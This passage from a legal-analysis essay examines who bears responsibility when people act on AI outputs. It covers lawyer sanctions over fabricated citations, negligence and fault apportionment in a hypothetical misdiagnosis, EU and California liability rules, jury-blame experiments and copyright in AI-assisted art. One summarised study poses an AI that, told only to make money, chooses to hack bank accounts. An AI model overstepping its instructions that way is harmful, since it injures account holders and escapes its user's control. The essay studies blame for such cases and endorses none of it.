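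The signer's duty has come up many times because lawyers have filed documents citing court decisions that an AI system made up. Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 such cases worldwide by November 2025, when several new ones were appearing each day. The total is bound to be much higher now, and it excludes invented citations that nobody noticed.

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry. A signer who looks up none of the cited cases hasn't made that inquiry. Several lawyers often work on one filing, so judges have had to decide how to treat the person who used the AI, those who signed it and those who were supposed to supervise.

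In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case about a hoverboard that allegedly caught fire, a filing cited nine decisions, eight of which didn't exist. One lawyer had asked his firm's in-house AI tool to add case law. A senior colleague and a local lawyer allowed their signatures to be added to the document without reading it. In February 2025 the judge fined the first lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. He considered that they had promptly admitted the mistake and paid the other side's costs.

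The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama prison case, gave much less weight to the lawyers' different roles. One lawyer had used ChatGPT to add citations to a colleague's draft. The colleague had filed it without checking the additions, and the head of their group had let his name appear on it without reviewing it. In July 2025 the judge publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She didn't sanction their firm, which she found had taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

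The Wyoming penalties roughly follow how much each lawyer contributed to the error. The Alabama penalties fit Chockler and Halpern's measure better, because each of the three lawyers could have stopped the filing by checking it. I find the Alabama approach more convincing as an account of a signer's duty, because a signature gives a court little assurance if the signer can say somebody else was supposed to read the document. But the Wyoming approach is fairer to a junior lawyer who signs on a superior's assurance. A court can combine the two by holding everyone responsible and varying the penalty.

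In a third case, *Lacey v. State Farm* in California, one law firm sent an AI-assisted outline to another, which used it in a brief without knowing where the citations came from. In May 2025 a retired judge acting for the court called this a collective failure. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 between them and sanctioned none of the individual lawyers. That seems right for work that passes between teams, because each may assume that the other has checked it.

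All these courts sanctioned people who owed them a professional duty, whereas the AI developers owed no such duty and had signed nothing. The rulings therefore give little guidance on whether a developer should compensate a client whose case suffers. They also concern an unusually easy check, since a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two.

### A summer reading list with ten imaginary books

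On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, 10 of which didn't exist. The list attributed invented novels to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same supplement. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had written the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers.

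Buscaglia told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI for the list. He said he normally checked its output but hadn't this time, and he accepted full blame. King Features said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that he hadn't told the company he had used it. It stopped working with him. The Sun-Times first said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. Melissa Bell, who runs the paper's parent organisation, later apologised and accepted that the paper, too, had failed its readers.

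Buscaglia's account is the most straightforward, and he was the only one of the three who knew that an AI supplied the titles. King Features had reason to complain that he concealed this. But it couldn't detect false titles by banning AI. As a company that sells articles to newspapers, it could have checked the list whoever wrote it, since Buscaglia might have invented or misremembered a book without any software.

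The newspaper's first explanation was accurate about who did the work, but it was a poor defence to readers. The supplement came with the paper and carried its name, so readers had good reason to assume that someone there had looked at it. Newspapers buy syndicated material partly to avoid the cost of producing and checking it themselves. Relying on the supplier can be sensible if the supplier checks, but the Sun-Times should have known whether King Features did.

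Nobody in this chain needed a court file or any expertise to check the list, unlike the editor with the fraud brief. At a minute per title, checking all of it would have taken 15 minutes.

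## How fault for harm is divided

A news site is responsible for what it publishes, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Most other harm from AI suggestions falls under negligence law, which allows a court to find several parties careless and divide the loss among them.

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with chest pain. AI software reads the nurse's notes and lists three possible diagnoses, with a strained muscle at the top. The doctor chooses that diagnosis and sends the patient home, telling him to come back if his breathing gets worse. It does get worse, but he waits two days. The real cause is a blood clot in his lung, which leaves him with lasting damage. A blood test had pointed to the clot, but the result was in another computer system that the hospital had never connected to the software.

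### What makes a choice negligent

California's general rule, restated in a state legislative analysis of an AI bill, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill, except to the extent that the injured person was also careless. To win a negligence case, a claimant must usually prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of damage.

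The doctor and the hospital clearly owe the patient a duty of care. A court could well find that the developer does too, because it sold software for diagnosing patients like him, even though it never dealt with him directly.

A breach is a failure to do what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability, P, and size, L, of the loss it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

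B < P × L

Suppose opening the blood test takes the doctor two minutes, worth about $5, and one in a thousand patients with these symptoms has a clot that only the test would reveal. If a missed clot costs $100,000, skipping the test saves $5 but creates an expected loss of $100, so skipping it is careless. Judges treat the formula as a guide and seldom put numbers in it, partly because the burden depends on who bears it. If the hospital allows six minutes per patient, the doctor has to take the two minutes from the physical examination. The hospital could have connected the two systems once and saved every doctor those two minutes.

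The claimant normally also has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. The doctor would have seen evidence of the clot if she had opened the blood test, so her omission made a difference. It is harder to tell whether the hospital's failure to connect the systems did, because she might have followed the software's top suggestion even with the blood test on the same screen. Research on automation bias gives the hospital's lawyers some support for arguing that she would have, but that argument is awkward for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

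The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen, even if they would not have foreseen every detail. The developer may not have known that this patient's notes would confuse the software, but it knew that some patients' notes would.

### When the choice breaks the chain

Another person's foreseeable carelessness usually doesn't "break the chain of causation", which would end the first party's responsibility for the harm. For example, a driver who injures a pedestrian generally remains liable if a hospital then treats the injury badly, because bad treatment is a known risk of needing treatment. A developer that sells diagnostic suggestions for doctors to check can likewise foresee that some doctors will check them poorly, which weakens its argument that the doctor's decision ended its responsibility.

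The developer has a better argument that the doctor's conduct broke the chain of causation if she knew the suggestion was wrong and used it anyway, or if she used the software on children after the developer had ruled that out. The argument is also better if she ignored the list and made her own diagnosis, since the software then contributed little to the mistake. An honest but careless choice from the list is much less likely to break the chain.

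In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how existing law applies to harm that nobody intended. The statement isn't binding, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* observes that few such cases have reached the courts. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The law firm Freshfields reports that the taskforce compares deliberate misuse of AI to a criminal's misuse of a knife, which is the criminal's own decision and probably breaks the chain of causation. The company may still be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the company should have prevented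 the misuse.

The doctor fits neither description, because she meant no harm but did make a decision. A closer example is a National Health Service trust that deploys a defective diagnostic tool. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the taskforce's view that the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because some of its duties to patients remain its own whoever supplies the equipment. The trust can then claim a contribution from the developer. The patient gets compensation without having to work out whether the trust or the developer was at fault.

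### How far the doctor stands between the developer and the patient

American drug companies have a well-established version of the developer's argument. Under the learned-intermediary rule, which an appeals court named in 1966, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than each patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, and controls whether the patient gets it. Most states also apply the rule to medical devices.

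Some of this reasoning applies to the doctor choosing among AI suggestions. She has examined the patient, who can't act on the software's list unless she does. If the developer told her that the software often misses clots in young people, she can use that warning better than the patient can.

But a drug label lists specific side effects, often with their frequencies, while a warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help anyone spot one. In the Pakistani trial, even doctors trained to evaluate AI advice reasoned worse when that advice was wrong. And unlike a pill, whose ingredients stay the same from month to month, a model can be replaced overnight by its developer, which can make last month's warnings out of date.

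The rule is also limited to failures to warn and doesn't cover defects in the product. A company that ships contaminated pills can't defend itself by saying that it warned the doctor about nausea. If a design flaw made the software put the wrong diagnosis first, the patient can argue that the flaw itself made the product unsafe, and the developer would need a different defense.

Even in warning cases, the doctor's choice doesn't always determine whether the manufacturer is liable. In *Himes v. Somatics*, a 2024 case about an electroshock device, California's Supreme Court held that a patient can show that an inadequate warning caused her injury even if a stronger one wouldn't have changed the doctor's recommendation. She must show that the doctor would have passed the stronger warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. The same reasoning could help a patient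 whose doctor would have told him about the software's weakness with clots, since he might then have insisted on seeing the blood test.

Under the rule, a developer therefore has a fair defense if it told doctors about a specific weakness they could check for. But the rule is a poor reason to hold a doctor fully liable for a wrong suggestion she had no practical way to detect.

### California's AB 316

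California bars defendants from arguing that AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule, in Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which AB 316 added, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It binds the doctor as well as the two companies, because she used the software.

Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow, which seems more accurate than the description of the bill as "a simple but powerful guardrail" by its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Defendants can't argue that the software acted on its own, but they can still present evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that somebody else was at fault, or that the harm was unforeseeable. In practice, the banned argument may be hard to distinguish from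 the argument that no reasonable company would have predicted what the software did, so the responsibility gap remains open for harm that really was unforeseeable.

AB 316 could make the doctor's position worse. A company that can no longer blame the software has more reason to blame the person who approved its suggestion, and the law expressly allows evidence of that person's fault. Colorado's rule for discrimination suits divides fault between developer and deployer and doesn't assign an individual a share in this way.

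### Strict liability for software in the EU

A patient in the European Union will soon be able to claim against the developer without proving that it was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software. Its recitals extend this to AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and treat their providers as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, but an older system can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

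The patient has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong diagnosis doesn't prove a defect, since nobody can expect software to be right every time. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The court must then presume the defect or link unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

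The rule on third parties matters most for someone who chooses among AI-generated options. If a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, that act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The doctor's poor choice therefore doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, although national law may let the developer recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital. The developer can still try to show that the software worked properly and that the doctor's choice was the only cause.

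An injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation. If a health app suggests three remedies and a user carelessly picks a harmful one for herself, a court may award her less compensation from the developer. If her doctor carelessly picks it for her, the developer still owes her the full amount.

The directive doesn't normally apply to the hospital, because the hospital didn't make the software. The hospital can become a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies another maker's system outside that maker's control and puts the result into service. If two companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes him.

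The directive would do less for the people harmed in the earlier examples. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim. A rejected job applicant or a whistleblower whose name leaked would normally have to rely on other laws.

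The recitals also exclude information. Under the previous directive, a reader sued an Austrian newspaper that had told people to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a list of diagnoses is information too. That argument seems weaker for diagnostic software than for a newspaper, because the software produces its advice by processing the patient's own data, and the directive covers damage that software causes when it runs. A person who asks a general chatbot for a home remedy may have a harder case.

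### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose the patient sues in the United States over the clot, which cost him $100,000, and the developer isn't a party to the case. The jury assigns 10% of the fault to the patient for waiting, 30% to the doctor for skipping the blood test, and 60% to the hospital for failing to connect the systems. This division of fault and of the duty to pay is called apportionment.

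Most American states reduce the patient's compensation by his own share of the fault, which leaves $90,000. Under proportionate liability, the doctor owes $30,000 and the hospital owes $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $90,000 from either of them, even if the other can't pay. Whoever pays more than their share can try to recover the excess from the other.

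| Rule | Patient receives if both can pay | If the doctor can't pay | If the hospital can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Missing share reallocated by fault | $90,000 | $85,714 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several | $90,000 | $90,000, all from the hospital | $90,000, all from the doctor |

The middle row shows a rule that some states use. If the patient can't collect the doctor's $30,000, he and the hospital split that loss in the ratio 10 to 60, so he bears another $4,286. Joint and several liability protects the patient best, but it can make a doctor with 30% of the fault pay 90% of the loss.

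Other states combine the rules or add thresholds. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but proportionate liability to pain and suffering. If $60,000 of this loss were economic and the doctor couldn't pay, the patient would receive $78,000. Some states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault, which here means only the hospital. In the few states that still apply contributory negligence, the patient would normally receive nothing because he was 10% at fault.

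The choice of rule matters less if the doctor is an employee, because the hospital then normally owes her share as well as its own, for a total of $90,000 under either main rule. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, though, and in their cases how fault is split can determine who pays.

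### Where jurors put the machine's share

None of these rules specifies how a jury should arrive at 10, 30 and 60. Software can't be a defendant, so a verdict form has no line for it, but some jurors may still blame the software. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment published in November 2026.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each person two of four stories. In one, criminals used AI to clone a voice and fake a kidnapping. The others involved a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants learned a simplified version of negligence law, then divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other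 three.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants did this more often when the story included the deployer among the causes of the harm. They assigned the AI some fault in 40% of the answers about the manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, but in 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

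Whether the AI's share of the fault then went to the wrong party depends on who should have received it. Three participants happened to give identical first answers about the leaked manuscript, but their later answers differed.

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
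| Participant C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B scaled the other three shares up proportionally to total 100%. Participant C moved fault onto the victim and the user, and reduced the deployer's share.

If the deployer should absorb everything the AI did, as an employer does for an employee, then both B and C let some blame leak to other people. By that standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If jurors should instead scale up the remaining shares, as many states do when a party at fault can't pay, then only C let blame leak. By that standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The second total excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, which left no shares to scale up. Both percentages measure how many answers leaked some blame, not how much blame leaked.

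The lower figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about the victim or the user. The higher one is more relevant to a legislator who wants companies to be fully responsible for their software, because participants like B would leave the victim with less money under that policy. By the higher count, blame shifted to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. But everyone lost the option of blaming the AI at the same point, and no comparison group divided the fault twice with that option still available, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts rather than responses to losing it.

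In a final round, the participants learned how their percentages would affect compensation. Some learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives the victim nothing at 50% fault. Participants moved across a threshold in just 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only gradual rules. One participant cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before.

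Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would help a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. They acknowledge that it wouldn't help when blame shifts to the victim. A careless user could also end up paying the deployer's share if the deployer has no money. The experiment provides little evidence about developers because it treated the deployer and the developer as one company.

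### A person paired with a machine

Other research suggests that people hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the person's teammate is an AI rather than another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a lender, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or approving loans that people couldn't afford, and the story didn't indicate which member had made it.

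Participants divided responsibility between the person and the partner on a scale from 0 to 100. The person received between 7 and 14 points more when the partner was an AI. This held whether participants imagined being that person or read about somebody else, and for a minor filing error as well as for serious harm. In the study of the filing error and falsified records, the person's share rose by 12 points on average. Participants in that study also rated the AI as less free to act independently, which statistically accounted for 5 of those points.

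The researchers consider an even split the rational answer because the story blamed neither member, but giving the human more of the blame may reflect a reasonable view of responsibility. Many people think software can't be at fault for a mistake the way a human colleague can. The scale also offered no way to blame the bank or the company that built the AI, so the human could get a high score simply because nobody else on the scale seemed able to answer for the mistake.

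### Chains of users, machines and developers

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) seem at first to find the opposite. In their five experiments, an AI hacks bank accounts, and participants rate each party separately from 0 to 100. When the user only told the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. In a second experiment, where the user specifically ordered the hacking, the user scored 87 and the AI 47.

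The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. Carro and Lagnado compared the person with the AI in the same story. When they swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts, the human received more blame than an AI that carried out the same order. Both papers therefore suggest that people hold a human to a higher standard than a machine in the same position. But a human who didn't choose the harmful step can still receive less blame than the machine that did.

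A selector is more like the user who ordered the hacking, because she has seen the action she approves. The comparison isn't exact, because that user thought of the crime, while the doctor accepted a diagnosis the software suggested and believed it was right.

Adding the developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. People held the developer about equally responsible for the hacking whether it had ignored its own safety tests or failed to run them. Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out the model's instructions also reduced the user's blame, from 50 to 28, when the user had set only the goal. These results suggest that a defendant can gain by describing the system in more detail. A doctor's lawyer, for example, has good reason to show the jury every component that helps turn the patient's notes into the list of diagnoses, and to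 name the company behind each one.

### Following advice and rejecting it

Most of these participants paid nothing to give their opinions. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice from a person or the language model GPT-4 recommending one of the options. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

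| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| To be selfish, from a person | 4.4 |
| To be selfish, from an AI | 4.3 |
| To be generous, from a person | 6.2 |
| To be generous, from an AI | 6.0 |

Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and rejecting good advice increased it. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no clear difference. When asked for their opinions, though, people rated the decision-maker about two points out of 100 more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a person. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this one is much smaller and didn't affect what people paid to punish. The participants knew what the advice recommended but never read it, so the experiment can't show whether especially persuasive advice would excuse the decision-maker more.

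Rejecting good advice also counts against doctors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. The gap was smaller for the cancer (79% compared with 64%). Fewer participants sided with the patient when they were told how often the AI made mistakes, at least in the brain bleed case.

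In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. The doctor got no similar benefit from rejecting a recommendation of unusual care and giving standard care instead.

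These results give doctors a reason to follow the software even when they doubt it. A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion can point out that the software made the same mistake, while one who overrules a correct suggestion leaves a record the patient's lawyer can show the jury. The law expects her to use her own judgement, but she may face the greatest risk in court when she does so and is wrong. The doctor with the chest-pain patient could also be in that position if the clot was second on the software's list, because the patient's lawyer will say that she had been warned.

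### What the stories leave out

The results conflict partly because the participants knew different amounts about what had happened. Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately left out who had made the mistake, and people shifted responsibility towards the human. Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party had done, and people blamed whichever party had chosen the harmful act. A court trial usually falls somewhere in between, because lawyers dispute who saw which warning and how much time they had. A software log showing that the doctor never opened the blood test could influence a jury more than any general view about AI.

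How people assign blame also depends on how they are asked. They can hold every party highly responsible when they rate each one separately, but if shares must add up to 100%, blaming the hospital more means blaming somebody else less. Jurors who apportion fault must divide a fixed total, so the separate ratings in the hacking experiments can't predict how they would divide a loss.

All of these participants answered alone in online studies. Real jurors hear witnesses and have to persuade one another, which could correct a snap judgement or entrench it. The stories also leave out much of what makes selection difficult. No participant saw a shortlist of plausible options, learned how many others a ranker had removed, or had to choose within six minutes. People who did the doctor's task before judging her might be more lenient, or they might notice the blood test and judge her more harshly.

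## Why choosing an output may earn no authorship

A person who picks an excellent image or text from a list of AI outputs may not own it, even though a doctor who picks the wrong diagnosis from such a list may have to pay for the harm. Copyright normally belongs first to a work's author, who can stop other people from copying it. The US Copyright Office holds that choosing a single AI output doesn't make anyone its author. On that view, a news site could be liable for an AI-written brief that its editor selected but unable to stop a rival site from copying it word for word.

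### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The main American test of this view is *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he worked, based on his own account. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each prompt produced a grid of four images. He picked one, asked for four variations on it, and finally accepted a single image. He then retouched it in Photoshop and used software to enlarge it.

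Allen applied to register the finished picture in September 2022 without mentioning AI. The Office learned about Midjourney from press coverage and asked for his prompts. He refused to share them, comparing the request to asking a magician to explain a trick, and described them only in general terms such as genre, tone, colours and composition. An examiner accepted that his edits added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering those alone if he disclaimed the Midjourney image underneath, but he declined. The Office refused registration in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, and he sued in September 2024, according to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, a law firm's summary of the case.

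Both sides agree that Allen contributed something. The Office says he could probably have registered the picture with a short disclaimer, but he wants the copyright to cover what Midjourney produced before he edited it.

Each side has asked the judge to rule without a trial. McBrayer expected a decision by the third quarter of 2026, but Allen was still waiting in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and nobody had reported a ruling by early December. A win for Allen might only send his application back to the Office, which argues that a court can tell it to reconsider but can't order it to register the picture. A loss could be narrow too, since the judge could uphold the refusal by finding only that some substantial part of the picture wasn't Allen's.

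### Cameras, chance and adoption

Copyright requires only a "minimal level of creativity". IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports Allen's argument that revising a prompt hundreds of times to match a picture in his head easily meets that standard. He compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a machine had recorded it. Allen also argues that unforeseen results are common in creative work and that the Copyright Office should not police an artist's methods.

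Allen also relies on a 1951 ruling about engravings based on old paintings. The court remarked that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the accident and own the copyright in it. Allen takes this to mean that artists can select and adopt results entirely outside their control.

The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the engraver's slip was still the engraver's own work. It argues that a person can adopt his own accident, but that approving something he didn't make doesn't make him its author. It cites a case in which a home builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished floor plan, but the court refused to treat the builder as an author of the plan. The Office treats chance as evidence of who determined the picture, not as a bar to copyright. In one example from the case record, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve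 green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. If the same words can lead to all twelve, they didn't determine what any one of them looks like.

That is a strong argument against prompts, but it doesn't fully address selection, because picking a pitcher determines which of the twelve is kept. Allen concedes in a footnote that choosing a shell on the beach may not make someone its owner. His case therefore depends on having guided the software towards the picture. The Office answers that the record contains no evidence that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. Each time, he could only take an image whole or try again. On this account he picked one image from about 2,500, a choice of roughly 11 bits. But the earlier images presumably affected Allen, who saw them before he rewrote the prompt, and the Office gives that no weight.

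Photography is a weaker analogy than it seems for a person who claims authorship because he chose among AI outputs. A wildlife photographer who takes 600 frames and publishes one chose the position, lens and exposure for all of them. She also owns the copyright in the 599 she rejected, so her authorship doesn't depend on choosing which one to publish.

A casual phone snapshot is a better example for Allen, because software sets the focus and exposure and the person only points and presses. Copyright usually protects such a photo, so it is fair to ask why his 624 attempts should count for less than one press. The Office would probably answer that the person still chose where to hold the phone and when to take the picture, whereas Midjourney placed the figures in Allen's scene. Allen's prompts might show that he specified more than the Office assumes, but he has kept them secret, and that probably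 hurts his case more than any theory of authorship does.

Courts also limit what a photographer owns. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, a 2013 case about a photo of a father carrying his daughter piggyback, the court held that the copyright didn't cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. By analogy, Allen would own only what he contributed, which is close to what the Copyright Office offered him.

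### One output and many

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), a U.S. Copyright Office report that drew on thousands of public comments, concluded that people who only write prompts don't have enough control over current systems to be the output's authors. It left room for a different answer if future systems give users more control.

Some of the comments proposed "authorship by adoption", the theory that accepting an output can be an act of authorship. One compared a user who keeps prompting to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it looks right. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the same user to a gambler spinning a roulette wheel. The Office agreed with the Guild that repeated prompting yields more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. The law professor Daniel Gervais argued by analogy that someone who goes into a gallery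 wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, hasn't painted it.

If Midjourney kept nothing from one prompt to the next, Allen's 624 prompts were like separate spins of a roulette wheel. When he asked for variations, the new images resembled the one he had picked. That is closer to painting, where earlier dabs stay on the canvas and affect what the painter does next.

The Office does accept copyright in a selection if a person creatively selects and arranges many elements. Its decisions on four works show which selections qualify.

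| Work | What the person did | What the Office registered |
|---|---|---|
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Chose one image after at least 624 prompts, then edited it | Nothing, because Allen refused to limit his claim |
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book | Wrote the text and arranged it with AI-generated images | The text and the overall selection and arrangement, but not the images |
| *Rose Enigma* | Drew a picture that AI turned into a realistic image | The parts of the drawing still visible in the result |
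| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Regenerated parts of an AI image and chose among the results | The selection and arrangement of the parts |

Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI company Invoke, made the last of these to test the rules. He started with an AI-generated image and used inpainting, which regenerates a chosen region and leaves the rest unchanged. He then chose from several versions of the new regions. Invoke claimed rights in the selection and arrangement of the regions but not in the regions themselves.

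Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) reports that the Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the picture on 30 January 2025, and that the alterations took only ten minutes. The application had compared the picture to a collage. In its letter, quoted in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025), the Office found enough human authorship in how Keirsey had selected, arranged and coordinated the material.

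The Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright rewards originality, not hard work. Invoke could therefore register its work after ten minutes of editing while Allen could not after 624 prompts, even if that seems unfair. Their claims also differed, since Invoke claimed an arrangement and Allen claimed everything in the picture.

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) calls the distinction between prompting and inpainting artificial, since both involve typing a prompt and judging the result. It argues that the only test should be whether someone made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. This criticism is fair for any rule that depends on which tool a person used.

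There is still a good reason to treat one output differently from many. Two people can arrange the same twenty AI images differently, and each can own their arrangement without owning the images. A single unaltered image has no arrangement, so a copyright in its selection would amount to a copyright in the image. For a similar reason, the Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements. The editor therefore earns no authorship by choosing one brief, but she might by choosing and arranging a page of twenty, or by rewriting one herself.

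### What *Thaler* didn't decide

The better-known case *Thaler v. Perlmutter* began when Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named his AI software, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

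Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had operated the machine, but the appeals court found that he had waived the argument, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. The court therefore did not decide whether prompting or choosing could make a person an author. Another firm, Munck Wilson, calls this a gap that *Allen* will address. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Thaler's case left the question open, because such a refusal sets no precedent.

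A California dispute over Tung Tung Sahur could raise the question of authorship in a case with far less human input. Tung Tung Sahur is a wooden figure with a baseball bat, one of the "Italian brainrot" characters popular with children. A young Indonesian man made the character in 15 minutes with seven prompts, according to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026). A French company that represents him asked a game developer for a licence, and the developer went to court to establish that nobody owns the character. The French company's lawyer points out that a drawing made in 30 seconds can have copyright, but the person who makes such a drawing decides where every line goes. The company has countersued under trademark law and hasn't tried to register a US copyright, so the court may never reach the question of authorship.

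### Courts that credit the user's choices

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result from the US agency in Allen's case. In *Li v. Liu*, a man had made an image with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and sued someone who used it without permission. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's report, the court also required an author to be human, but it held that the man's selection of more than 150 prompts, together with his later adjustments, made the image his own intellectual achievement and a personal expression.

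The US Copyright Office asks who determined the details of the picture, while the Beijing judges asked whether the process as a whole reflected the user's personal judgement. The Beijing test is more favourable to people who choose among outputs, because someone who rejects hundreds of images for good reasons is exercising judgement even if software drew every line. It is also harder to apply, because that judgement may leave no trace in the image.

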